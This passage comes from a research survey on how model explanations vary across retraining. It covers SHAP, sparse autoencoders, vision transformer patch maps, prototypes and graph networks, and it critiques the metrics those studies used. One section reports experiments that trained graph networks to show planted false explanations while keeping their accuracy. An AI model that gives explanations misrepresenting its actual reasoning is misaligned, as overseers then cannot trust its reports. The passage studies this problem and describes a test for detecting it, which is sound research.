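More recently, *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2025) examined whether explanations from repeated training vary smoothly or fall into distinct groups. It first studied logistic regressions and random forests on two datasets, COMPAS and Breast Cancer (569 tumours described by 30 measurements). The method uses SHAP to compute a list of feature scores for each trained model, then sorts these lists into groups. It chooses the number of groups by the silhouette score, which is high when explanations lie close to others in their own group and far from the nearest other group. An entropy score measures how evenly the runs are spread across groups, from 0 when there is a single group to 1 when all groups are the same size.

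Both kinds of model produced several groups at similar accuracy, fairly balanced on Breast Cancer and more lopsided on COMPAS. The logistic regression result is surprising because, with fixed data and a fixed penalty, the model has one best solution, which every seed should reach.

The explanation is that Bensmail varied C, the setting that controls the penalty, reasoning that analysts try several values when they choose a model. In a control experiment on artificial data, a fixed C gave one group, while a varying C gave several. Bensmail nevertheless states in the abstract that variation in the settings does not explain the differences, and notes in support that some groups had nearly the same average C. This is weak evidence, because one group could have the middle values of C and another both extremes.

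The calculation can also create groups. The 2025 version subtracts the average explanation from each list and rescales the result to length 1. Suppose four explanations lie along a line, at −3, −1, 1 and 3 from the average. Rescaling moves them to −1, −1, 1 and 1, so evenly spaced explanations become two separate groups. Rescaling also hides how large the differences were. Averaging over more trees makes random forests from different seeds more alike, but the method would scale even tiny differences from the average up to length 1.

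A February 2026 revision drops the subtraction and accepts several groups only if the silhouette score passes a threshold. It also replaces most of the main experiments. The table combines results from both versions.

| Model | Data | What varied | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Artificial control | Seed, with C fixed | One |
| Logistic regression | Breast Cancer | C | Two, along a continuous path |
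| Random forest | Breast Cancer and COMPAS | Seed | Several |
| Neural network | Breast Cancer | Seed | One |
| Neural network | Adult (census incomes) | Seed | Two in each of five data splits |

For logistic regression, the whole effect comes from the penalty and none from the seed. Bensmail analysed each split of the data separately, so the groups don't come from mixing different samples either. In the revised version, the explanations move smoothly from one group to the other as C changes, so the division into two groups is only a convenience. The explanations do still change, though. The Breast Cancer measurements include the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei, which are almost interchangeable. A strong penalty spreads weight across such variables, while a weak one allows large opposing weights. The seed can still affect the explanations indirectly if the analyst chooses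 C by testing it on random subsets of the data.

A random forest's seed has a larger effect because it determines which cases and variables are available to each tree. Changing the seed is similar to resampling the existing data. But a forest of hundreds of trees is too large for a person to follow, so its SHAP scores are post-hoc explanations.

The neural networks, which also lack built-in explanations, show the effect of the seed alone most clearly. On Adult, a dataset of about 32,000 people, Bensmail trained 200 networks for each of five splits. Mean accuracy was 85.2% to 85.5%, with a standard deviation of at most 0.2 percentage points. The entropy figures imply that the smaller group contained 34% to 41% of the runs. Two networks from different groups gave the same person a 50.0% probability of a high income, but capital gains counted strongly against a high income in one explanation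 and only weakly in the other. The same architecture produced a single group on the Breast Cancer dataset, so the data matter as well as the type of model.

Bensmail warns that averaging explanations from separate groups can produce a "ghost explanation" that no trained model has. This is a serious objection for trees and networks. For example, averaging a tree that tests tail and crest with one that tests wings and eye stripe does not give a tree with two tests. The objection is much weaker for logistic regression and for additive models with fixed bins. Their loss is bowl-shaped, so averaging the weights of two good models gives a real model whose loss is no higher than that of the worse one. The averaged weights are that model's built-in explanation.

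*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made identical predictions and found that those predictions were attributed to different features in more than a third of cases. The attributions differed systematically between trees and linear models, across several seeds and with two post-hoc methods, SHAP and LIME. The paper also gives a theoretical argument that more data or better tuning would not remove the disagreement. An analyst who replaces a logistic regression with a tree should therefore expect different explanations even if every prediction stays the same, and retraining either model on its own would not reveal this.

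## The same test on networks without built-in explanations

Prototypes, attention weights and edge masks can all change with the random seed. An ordinary image classifier has none of these, but researchers can use a post-hoc method to estimate which pixels influenced its output, then retrain it and check whether the same pixels matter. If the important pixels change as much as built-in explanations do, the instability probably comes from how neural networks train, and building an explanation into the model neither causes nor prevents it.

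### One hundred networks for each source of randomness

Apicella and colleagues ran the most systematic experiment on ordinary networks. They trained small networks with two hidden layers on three tabular datasets: ISOLET (617 measurements of each spoken letter), handwritten digits (64 pixel values) and Waveform (21 values from mixed signals). They also trained ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

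The researchers trained four pools of 100 networks on each dataset. Only the starting weights differed in one pool, only the order of the data in another, and only the dropout choices in a third. In the last pool all three varied, as in normal training. They repeated this with four batch sizes, for a total of 80 pools and 8,000 networks.

Four post-hoc methods then scored the input features. Vanilla gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each feature. Integrated gradients add up this response along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Occlusion covers parts of the input and records how the output changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units at each layer. The researchers compared the highest-scoring features by top-k overlap.

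On the tabular data, different starting weights generally produced the lowest overlap, while changing the data order or dropout left the explanations more alike. Varying everything together lowered the overlap about as much as varying the starting weights alone. The pattern was similar for all four methods, including gradients and occlusion, which depend only on how the output responds to the input. Two networks that compute the same function therefore get the same explanation from these methods, even if their weights differ. When these methods disagree about two networks that give an input the same label, the networks must respond differently to changes in that input.

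Whenever the researchers held a source fixed, they set its seed to 0, so all 100 networks in a data-order pool began from the same starting weights. Different starting weights might have made the later training steps matter more or less.

Differences between the sources were smaller on images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar low-level features in every run, but they cannot rule out an effect of the data because they trained no convolutional networks on the tables. They also suggest that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top tenth of an explanation contains about 307 values. However, the chance level for the top tenth of features is 0.10 whether there are 64 features or 3,072. Chance agreement on photographs more likely comes from their composition, since unrelated networks may all rely most on the middle of the picture.

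Networks in a larger Rashomon set did not necessarily agree less. On ISOLET, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, and 0.8 to 1.2 points when only data order or dropout did. Fewer networks therefore came close to the best one when the starting weights varied, but those that did tended to agree least. On the images, widening the tolerance added many more networks to the set but hardly changed the overlap. The experiment ranks the sources of randomness against each other but does not compare them with chance, so it does not show how much evidence two networks typically share.

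### How many runs are enough

Most of the retraining studies on built-in explanations used three to ten runs. Apicella and colleagues tested whether 100 runs were enough by drawing random samples of different sizes from their trained networks, 500 times per setting. For each sample, they calculated the share of networks within the accuracy tolerance. The table gives the median results in percentage points.

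| Networks in the sample | Standard deviation of the estimate | Distance from the full-pool figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 14.3 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

If half of all networks qualify, a researcher who trains only ten could easily report 40% or 60%. The distance in the top row is also larger than the standard deviation, which suggests a systematic error in addition to the noise. The best of ten networks is usually less accurate than the best of 100, so a small sample lowers the accuracy threshold and a larger share of networks qualifies.

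Training ten times as many networks cut the standard deviation of the share of good networks to about a third, close to the expected reduction by a factor of the square root of ten. These figures don't apply directly to agreement between explanations, but an average agreement across runs would probably become more precise at a similar rate. The ten-run studies of concept bottleneck models and edge masks would then be about a third as precise as studies with 100 runs.

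Small studies are even worse at finding rare explanations. If training produces a different explanation in one run out of ten on average, a study with ten runs has a 35% chance of missing it, and a study with three runs has a 73% chance. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Apicella and colleagues caution that 100 networks may not be enough for other data or measures.

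### The opaque model that scored 94%

An earlier study reported much more dramatic instability. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained a few networks per architecture with different seeds, data orders or dropout rates and computed SHAP scores for each. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced a given list of scores. If M is the share it gets right,

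consistency = 1 − average of 2 · |M − 0.5|

Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. Networks that detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays had a consistency of 0.33, which corresponds to a classifier that is right 83% of the time. On handwritten digits, consistency was 0.07 for a convolutional network and 0.94 for a support vector machine.

The measure is sensitive to very small differences. If one network gives some pixel a slightly higher score in every image, the classifier can always identify that network and consistency drops to 0, even if both networks highlight the same pen strokes. A score of 0.07 therefore doesn't mean that two networks share only 7% of their reasons.

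The support vector machine that Watson and colleagues used compares each digit with many training examples through a non-linear similarity function, a calculation nobody could follow by hand. But its training problem has a single lowest point, which should stay the same whatever the seed or the order of the data. The most repeatable explanations in the study were post-hoc explanations of this opaque model.

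### Post-hoc explanations that did repeat

Neural networks can also give repeatable explanations. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compared fine-tuned language models that all reached 100% test accuracy on a simple task. Their explanations, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, were almost identical across runs, and slightly less similar when the researchers shuffled the words in each sentence.

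The study correlated each explanation with the average of the others, which gives higher values than comparing pairs because averaging cancels much of the noise. With ten runs, a correlation of 0.5 between pairs becomes 0.67 with the average. This hardly matters when agreement is nearly perfect, but it would make a less stable model look more stable than it is. The simplicity of the task may matter more. If a sentence contains only one useful clue, every accurate model has to use it, just as a graph network that detects benzene has to find the ring.

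*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) showed that training randomness can affect explanations on real text. It used CamemBERT, a French language model, fine-tuned to separate news from opinion. The study covers only one combination of model, explanation method and task.

*Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) covers a harder problem, predicting which molecular fragments an immune cell's receptor will recognise. For each of two models, the explanations from three training runs with different seeds also highlighted similar regions of the molecules. The comparison was only visual, and three runs could easily miss a less common explanation.

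When post-hoc explanations vary, the trained model is often the cause. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) trained five networks per online course on student data. Changing the network's seed altered feature importance far more than changing the explainer's seed, which made almost no difference for two courses. A built-in explanation removes the explainer's noise, so it would add little stability on data like these. It could add more on the two large datasets in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, where the explainer caused most of the disagreement.

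### Boosted trees and graph networks in traffic

The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Rashomon in the Streets*, by Spieker and colleagues. It used 2,131 short scenes from real traffic in which people had marked the objects relevant to the driver. Each model had to identify which object caused the car's action, such as a pedestrian who made it stop. The models received descriptions of how far away the objects were, how they moved and where they were relative to each other.

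One group of models were gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. They processed the car and one other object at a time, while the other group, graph neural networks, processed the whole scene. The researchers kept every model with at least 95% of the best performance in its group, which left all 100 boosting models but only 32 of the 116 graph networks.

To compare complete rankings of the features they used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all models rank the features identically. It averaged 0.32 for the boosting models and 0.07 for the graph networks. W depends on the number of models m, but a standard formula converts it to the average rank correlation between pairs:

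average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

The result is 0.31 for the boosting models and 0.04 for the graph networks, so two graph networks ranked the features almost independently of each other.

When the researchers counted only the models that had found the right object, W rose to 0.40 and 0.14. For the graph networks, at least, the rise may be an artefact. The average W of m unrelated rankings is 1/m, which is 0.03 for 32 networks but 0.5 for two. Scenes that only a few networks got right would therefore have a high W even if the rankings were unrelated. This could also explain why W reached 1.00 in one case.

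Spieker and colleagues also measured agreement on the top features with a version of Fleiss' kappa, and found values of 0.6 to 0.9 somewhat reassuring. That version assumes two models agree by chance half the time on whether a feature belongs on the list. But when each list contains only one of 42 features, nearly every feature is absent from both lists, so models that each picked a feature at random would get a kappa of about 0.91. With five features, they would get about 0.58. The high values are therefore little evidence that the models agree, and the rankings are a better measure.

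The researchers used post-hoc attribution for both groups, so even the rankings don't compare built-in explanations with post-hoc ones. They call the boosting models interpretable, but concede that large collections of trees may need the same explanation methods as opaque models. The two groups also differed in their inputs, tasks and sources of randomness. The study supports only the conclusion that boosted trees ranked features more consistently than graph networks did in this setting.

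### Reading the patches of a vision transformer

Some post-hoc explanations have so little connection to the prediction that training barely constrains them. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) found this for a popular way of inspecting vision transformers. These networks cut a photograph into patches and represent each patch as a vector. Another vector, the class token, collects information from the patches, and a final layer called the head usually computes class scores from that vector alone. To try to see where the network detects an elephant, researchers also apply the head to each patch vector and map the resulting elephant scores.

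One would expect the patches on the elephant to score higher than the background. They did for 98.4% of images in one standard transformer, but for only 6.4% in another with the same architecture and a different training method, so the second network's maps usually highlighted the background instead of the elephant. The first network was 91.2% accurate and the second 92.4%.

To isolate the effect of the seed, Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial images, each with an object hidden in noise, using three seeds for each of 147 settings. Most settings favoured one kind of map, but a different seed could produce another kind. In at least one setting, one seed produced maps that highlighted the object, another produced maps that highlighted the background, and the third produced maps that did not separate the two. These examples show that changing the seed alone can change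 the kind of map, but they do not establish how often this happens.

A theorem shows why equally accurate networks can still have different explanations. For a simplified transformer, Schaffer and colleagues constructed a family of weights controlled by one number, α. The class scores are identical and optimal throughout the family. Patches on the object score higher on average when α is positive, and background patches do when α is −1 or less. The difference disappears as α grows very large in either direction. The training loss is the same for all these versions because it depends only on the class scores.

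Large models may still be consistent in practice. Schaffer and colleagues examined 29 models of different sizes that other researchers had trained from scratch, on different amounts of data, to match images with captions. In every model, the object scored higher than the background in only 2.0% to 13.8% of images. These training runs all produced the same kind of map, even though many kinds are compatible with the same predictions.

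A ProtoPNet has less of this freedom because its patch similarities feed directly into the species totals. Reversing them would change the predictions unless the last layer's weights were also reversed. This is a reason to expect built-in explanations to be more stable, although the loss constrains only the totals, not how much each prototype contributes to them.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

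Researchers have counted recurring features most thoroughly in sparse autoencoders, which are also post-hoc tools. For an internal vector h of a trained network, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), and then ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z measures how active one feature is, and σ sets most entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and training brings the reconstruction ĥ close to h. The result is a dictionary of features, many of which people can describe in words.

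In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose changed only the starting weights of the dictionary. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller language model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42%. They counted a feature as shared only if both its encoder direction (in W_enc) and its decoder direction (in W_dec) matched it to the same counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

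Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia from different seeds and still did not get a complete list of features. About 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear descriptions, so a single dictionary misses features that a person would find meaningful. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, to see which features recur. The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and compared only the directions in W_dec. They call features that recurred in at least 95% of runs stable (about 52% of features) and those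 that recurred in at most 5% unstable (about 10%).

The stable features carried most of the useful signal. They were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still harmed the reconstruction of the internal vectors and the prediction of the next word much less than removing the stable ones. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words.

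Together, the unstable features occupied a subspace, a smaller region of the vector space, that was similar from seed to seed, so they were not simply noise. Different features can describe the same subspace, just as a head score and a wing score contain the same information as their sum and difference. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models.

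The design of the dictionary also mattered. The table compares versions that keep most features inactive in different ways. TopK allows a fixed number of active features, ReLU penalises activity, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

| Version | Active features | Variation reconstructed | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
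| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU version was far more stable than the TopK version but reconstructed less. JumpReLU matched the larger TopK version's reconstruction with a third as many unstable features, although it used more active features.

In a control experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, stable features largely disappeared, but automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well. An explanation that looks sensible may therefore not reflect anything the network has learned.

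Features can also have similar descriptions but behave differently. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, trained dictionaries with three seeds on one network that predicts deaths in intensive care. In 77% of matched pairs, the two features shared at least two of their three main clinical variables, compared with 1.2% by chance. But the correlation between their activity across patients was only 0.41, compared with 0.09 by chance. A doctor might therefore read nearly the same definition in two dictionaries but see it applied to different patients.

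Yeo and colleagues also compared dictionaries from different networks, which is closer to retraining a whole model. For a network with the same architecture and extra pretraining, 88% of pairs shared their main variables, but the correlation across patients fell to 0.23.

### What the dictionaries suggest about prototypes

If prototypes behave like these features, the ones that matter for many photographs should tend to return after retraining, while rarely used ones appear in some retrainings and not others. A group of prototypes might also carry the same information after retraining even if the individual prototypes change. Researchers could test this by recording every prototype's similarity scores in two ProtoPNets on the same new photographs and checking whether a weighted sum of one network's scores can predict each score of the other. If it can, but the individual prototypes have no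 good match, the networks have extracted the same information and divided it differently among their prototypes.

This is only an analogy, because changing an autoencoder's seed changes the dictionary but not the network underneath, whereas retraining a ProtoPNet also changes the vectors that the prototypes are compared with. That could make prototypes less stable than dictionary features. The training objectives also differ, since a dictionary is trained to reconstruct as much of each vector as possible, while a ProtoPNet is trained to classify the species and may not use the wing if the beak is sufficient.

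Projection, however, may reduce the number of ways training can divide the same information, because a prototype tied to a real patch cannot be an arbitrary mixture of directions. Even if the same subspace recurred across retrainings, that would be of little help to a birdwatcher, who sees individual patches and not the space they span.

### No general ranking

None of these studies shows that built-in explanations are generally more or less consistent across retrainings than post-hoc ones. Madhyastha and Jain came closest to comparing the two types on equal terms, and found that both varied in much the same way. But they computed both types for the same text networks, so their result cannot show whether a model designed around its explanation trains more consistently than one that is not.

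Repeatability varies widely within both post-hoc and built-in explanations. Post-hoc explanations were far more repeatable for a support vector machine than for a convolutional network, and built-in curves were far more repeatable for neural basis models than for neural additive models. Whether an explanation is built in therefore tells us less about its repeatability than whether the training loss has a single minimum and whether the task has only one sufficient piece of evidence.

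A post-hoc explanation can be steadier than a built-in one. If two runs compute the same function, occlusion gives the same result for both, while their built-in explanations can still differ if the two models divide the same information differently. But the patch maps of vision transformers, which are also post-hoc explanations, can invert without changing any prediction.

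## What instability means for trusting a model's explanation

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's card debt, and an equally accurate model would have rejected it because of recent credit inquiries. Researchers disagree about whether the second model casts doubt on the explanation for the first model's decision.

### Three positions on equally good models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works, and argues that interpretable models provide explanations that are faithful to what they compute. By this definition, if the bank's model refused the loan because of card debt, then card debt is the true reason, whatever a second model would have done. Rudin doesn't claim that other models never matter, and several of her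 papers are about them. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) adds that picking one model fixes everybody's score, so people can study that model's errors and the harm they cause. The paper contrasts this with the whole distribution of models that training could have produced.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that a true reason may still be a poor justification. People assumed that only one model could be the most accurate, so accuracy seemed to justify choosing it. If several models are equally accurate, accuracy can't explain why a lender used one rather than another. In their example, an applicant is refused a loan for a valid reason that would be hard to act on. Another model might make the same predictions and give this person an easier route to a loan, so the applicant can reasonably ask why the lender didn't choose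 it.

Black and colleagues note that, in theory, there is always an equally accurate model that reverses a given person's prediction. If its existence were enough to sustain this objection, no model could justify any decision. How often ordinary training gives a different reason is more informative. A reason that returns in 99 of 100 retrainings depends much less on the random seed than one that returns in 40.

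Creel and Hellman, whose view Black and colleagues discuss, think arbitrary decisions are a problem only when every decision maker uses the same algorithm, so the same person is rejected everywhere. That may be fair for hiring, where a rejected applicant can try another company. But *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) points out that law and medicine typically involve a single high-stakes decision with no equivalent alternative.

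Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, see the same multiplicity as an opportunity. In their experience, users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they get, because they can see its flaws. A list of all the good models lets them pick a better one without further training. An interactive program displays one such list, the 1,365 best sparse decision trees for the COMPAS data. Participants in Proto-RSet's user study had a similar choice when they removed prototypes that showed coloured squares.

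The first position depends on the explanation being faithful, and the other two are about differences between models. Much of the literature treats these two issues as one problem.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) treats disagreement between equally accurate models as a reason to question whether their explanations are faithful. This makes sense only if "faithful" means true to the data. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) defines faithfulness this way, as the degree to which an explanation reflects the true relationships between features and outcomes. Under that definition, two contradictory explanations can't both be fully faithful.

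Differing explanations from two retrainings can both be faithful in the usual sense, which concerns only the model that gave the explanation. The two decision trees for larks and pipits had no tests in common, yet each path was exactly what its tree computed. The disagreement between the trees is therefore not evidence that either explanation is unfaithful.

### Accurate graph networks with unrelated explanations

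A built-in explanation isn't guaranteed to be faithful, even in the usual sense. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves this for graph networks in which one part selects a piece of the graph and another predicts the label from that piece.

In their example, the network classifies graphs by whether they have more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, so the presence of these nodes is useless for the task. The first part of the network can compare the numbers of red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The second part only has to learn that violet means "more blue". This network is always right, and its explanation is always a single green or violet node. A user would conclude that these nodes determine the answer.

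The explanation correctly describes the second part, but the first part makes the decision, and the explanation leaves out how it does so. The theorem covers GSAT, CAL, SMGNN and two other designs. It assumes that the first part makes all-or-nothing selections and that every graph contains a set of fixed nodes, one for each class. Training for accuracy doesn't prevent this solution. A penalty on large explanations may even encourage it, because a single node is the smallest possible explanation.

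Rudin and her co-authors wrote in 2024 that the explanations of interpretable models "must be faithful and complete by design". That holds for a small decision tree, whose path includes every test that led to the answer, but not for a network that shows only its last step. ProtoPNet is in between, because users see the similarities and weights but not how the backbone computed the patch vectors, which can contain information from outside the patch.

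Azzolin and colleagues also deliberately trained networks to give false explanations. They chose irrelevant nodes for each class, such as background pixels in pictures of digits or punctuation in film reviews, and added a term to the training loss that rewarded highlighting those nodes. They tried three designs on four datasets, with five seeds per combination. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the explanations matched the planted ones with an average F1 score above 92%, and the standard deviation across seeds was at most 2.6 points. Accuracy hardly fell. For example, on a collection of molecules, GSAT scored 79.6% with planted explanations and 80.6% without.

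Useless explanations can also appear when nobody plants them. Azzolin and colleagues trained the networks normally, with settings that favoured small explanations. SMGNN was 98.9% accurate on the coloured graphs, and in their examples it highlighted green and violet nodes. On the digit images, it highlighted background pixels, while GSAT correctly highlighted the digits. The theorem shows that a perfectly accurate model can give useless explanations, but whether training produces them depends on the model's design and the data.

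A common test of faithfulness can miss that an explanation omits what the network relied on. Take a graph with five red nodes and three blue ones, whose explanation is the green node. If a tester deletes everything except the green node, the network finds no red or blue nodes, selects green again and gives the same answer, so the explanation passes. Azzolin and colleagues' test keeps the highlighted nodes and adds back different selections of the others. If any selection changes the answer, the explanation has left out something the network relied on. In this graph, adding back the violet node, two blue nodes and one red node changes the answer, so the explanation fails. With 50 tries per graph, this test rejected between 48% and 100% of the planted explanations, depending on the network and dataset. Some older tests rejected almost none on the coloured graphs. But the new test can't detect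 when an explanation contains everything relevant along with much that is irrelevant.

### Faithfulness and agreement across runs

Faithfulness and agreement across runs can occur in any combination.

| | Repeats across runs | Changes between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Least-squares weights for wing and tail, which stay close to 0.5 and 0.5 in fresh samples of 10,000 birds | Trees for larks and pipits, which replace both tests when one bird is missing |
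| Unfaithful | Graph networks trained to highlight punctuation, which do so with every seed | Networks for the coloured graphs, if violet means "more blue" in one run and "more red" in another |

For the last case, Azzolin and colleagues proved that swapping the two colours leaves accuracy unchanged. They didn't measure how often retraining swaps them.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones, and that trustworthy explanations should have some insights in common. When an explanation recurs across retrainings, that is useful evidence that it isn't an accident of the seed. But repetition can't expose errors from the model's design, training objective or data, because these stay the same in every run. The planted explanations, for example, recur because every run has the same extra term in its loss.

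Conversely, a faithful explanation can change between retrainings when the data contain redundant evidence, such as a beak and a wing that are each enough to identify the bird.

### Debugging a model that stays fixed

Someone who wants to know why a deployed model made a mistake needs a faithful explanation of that model. Instability matters little for this purpose, because they don't need to know what another seed would have produced.

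Rudin gives an example from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the data included accounting records of cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the models led to much larger gains, because it revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. Such discoveries remain valid after retraining, since a wrong date in a cable record is wrong no matter which model led someone to check it.

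Built-in explanations have an advantage here, because post-hoc methods can give several answers about one fixed model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that repeated runs of SHAP sometimes disagreed on feature rankings about as much as a random baseline, even for predictions that a trained model made with at least 90% confidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to report whether exactly one of two inputs was on. They found many parts of the network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several incompatible interpretations of a single part.

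Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it correctly predicts what the model will do or lets someone change what it does. That standard suits debugging a single model. In Steerling-8B, for example, a user can find the concepts that contributed to an unwanted output, suppress one, and see whether the output changes.

Instability becomes a problem again if fixing a fault requires retraining the model. The new model may no longer have that fault but have a new one, so the developer has to inspect its explanations from the beginning.

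### Learning which features matter in the world

Instability is a much bigger problem for a scientist or credit analyst who reads a model to learn about the world. Rudin and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict loan defaults from 23 features of people's credit histories. The table shows how much the loss rose for four of these models when the researchers scrambled one feature.

| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate | Inquiries in the last six months | Share of revolving credit in use |
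|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

An analyst who had only the logistic regression would report that the use of revolving credit matters most of the three, while one who had only the additive model would report that it doesn't matter at all, and both would be right about their models. These are different kinds of model, so retraining any one of them would probably change the figures less. The additive model's low figures also don't mean that debt has no effect on its predictions, because some of the other 20 features may contain the same information.

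Some disagreements are less serious. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four independent features and trained five accurate models on them. SHAP ranked inquiries first and credit history second for all five. Two models reversed the order of the other two features, whose true scores were almost equal, at 25 and 24. The models disagreed only about this near tie, though Li presents the result as evidence that no single explanation is reliable. Correlated features, such as the wing and the tail, cause much larger disagreements.

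### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

Instead of trusting one model, an analyst can look for what all the good models have in common. One way is to report a feature's smallest and largest importance across these models, but this range can change with the data. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* with an artificial dataset of 124 cases. They made 500 new versions of it by drawing cases at random, allowing repeats. Across these versions, the number of good models ranged from ten to over 10,000. In one version, the importance of a certain feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models did not rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model relied on it.

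Their method therefore combines the results from many resampled datasets. For each one, a program lists every good model and computes how important feature j is to each. It then calculates the share of models for which the importance is at most k, and averages these shares over the datasets:

RID_j(k) = average over datasets b of [ good models in b with importance of j ≤ k ] / [ all good models in b ]

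An importance of zero means a model gains nothing from the feature, so 1 − RID_j(0) is the share of good models that benefit from it, averaged over the resampled datasets. Suppose three resampled datasets have 4, 100 and 10 good models, of which 3, 20 and 10 benefit from the wing. The shares are 0.75, 0.20 and 1.00, which average 0.65. Pooling all 114 models would give only 0.29, because the dataset with 100 good models would outweigh the other two.

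The number of resampled datasets B needed to estimate RID_j(k) to within t, with probability 1 − δ, is

B ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, B is 738. More resampling reduces only this error and doesn't make up for a small or unrepresentative original dataset.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four artificial problems with known rules. It separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, as did four of the other methods they tried. It did better than the alternatives at a harder test, predicting from one dataset how important each feature would be in new datasets. Its intervals contained the new values 95% of the time, while every alternative in this comparison had at least one feature for which it almost always missed. On problems with noise, its intervals also varied less between independently generated datasets, with a median similarity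 of 0.69, compared with less than 0.55 for two methods that consider all good models but use only one dataset.

They then used small decision trees and 100 candidate variables to look for genes that predict how active HIV is in infected human cells. The top-ranked gene, LINC00486, was important in 78.4% of good models on average, and no earlier publication had linked it to HIV. Three other genes that the method highlighted were already known to be linked to the virus. The ordinary range of importance for LINC00486 included zero in 96.2% of the resampled datasets, so using that range would have missed the gene.

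Donnelly and colleagues take the result as strong evidence that good models need LINC00486. But the same figure means that about a fifth of good models gained nothing from it, so LINC00486 is a promising candidate for experiments but not indispensable. The cells also came from only two donors, so resampling them shows how the result depends on which cells are in the data, but not how it would change with other patients.

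The share also depends on how one counts models. If a list contains 50 nearly identical trees that all use the wing and one quite different tree that uses the tail, the wing gets 98% of the count. The proof that the method recovers the true importance assumes that models with a loss close enough to that of the true process also have similar importances. That assumption fails if two features are exact copies, and it is doubtful for highly correlated ones such as the wing and the tail. The method also needs a list of the good models. So far, such lists exist for decision trees, linear models and a few other classes, but not for neural networks.

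### Averages that no model computes

An average explanation over many good models may describe none of them, in which case Bensmail calls it a ghost explanation. This is usually acceptable for a scientist asking about the data, but presenting the average as the reason for a particular decision is a serious problem. If 65% of good credit models rely on card debt but the bank's own model does not, it would be false to tell an applicant that card debt led to the refusal.

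The bank could avoid the mismatch by letting the collection of models make the decision too, as explanation ensembles do for graph networks. The combined explanation would then describe the system in use, but that system would be harder to follow than one small tree. Fisher and colleagues also warn that ensembles may only move the ambiguity from the choice of model to the choice of ensemble, because many different ensembles may fit the data equally well.

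### Giving a person reasons for a decision

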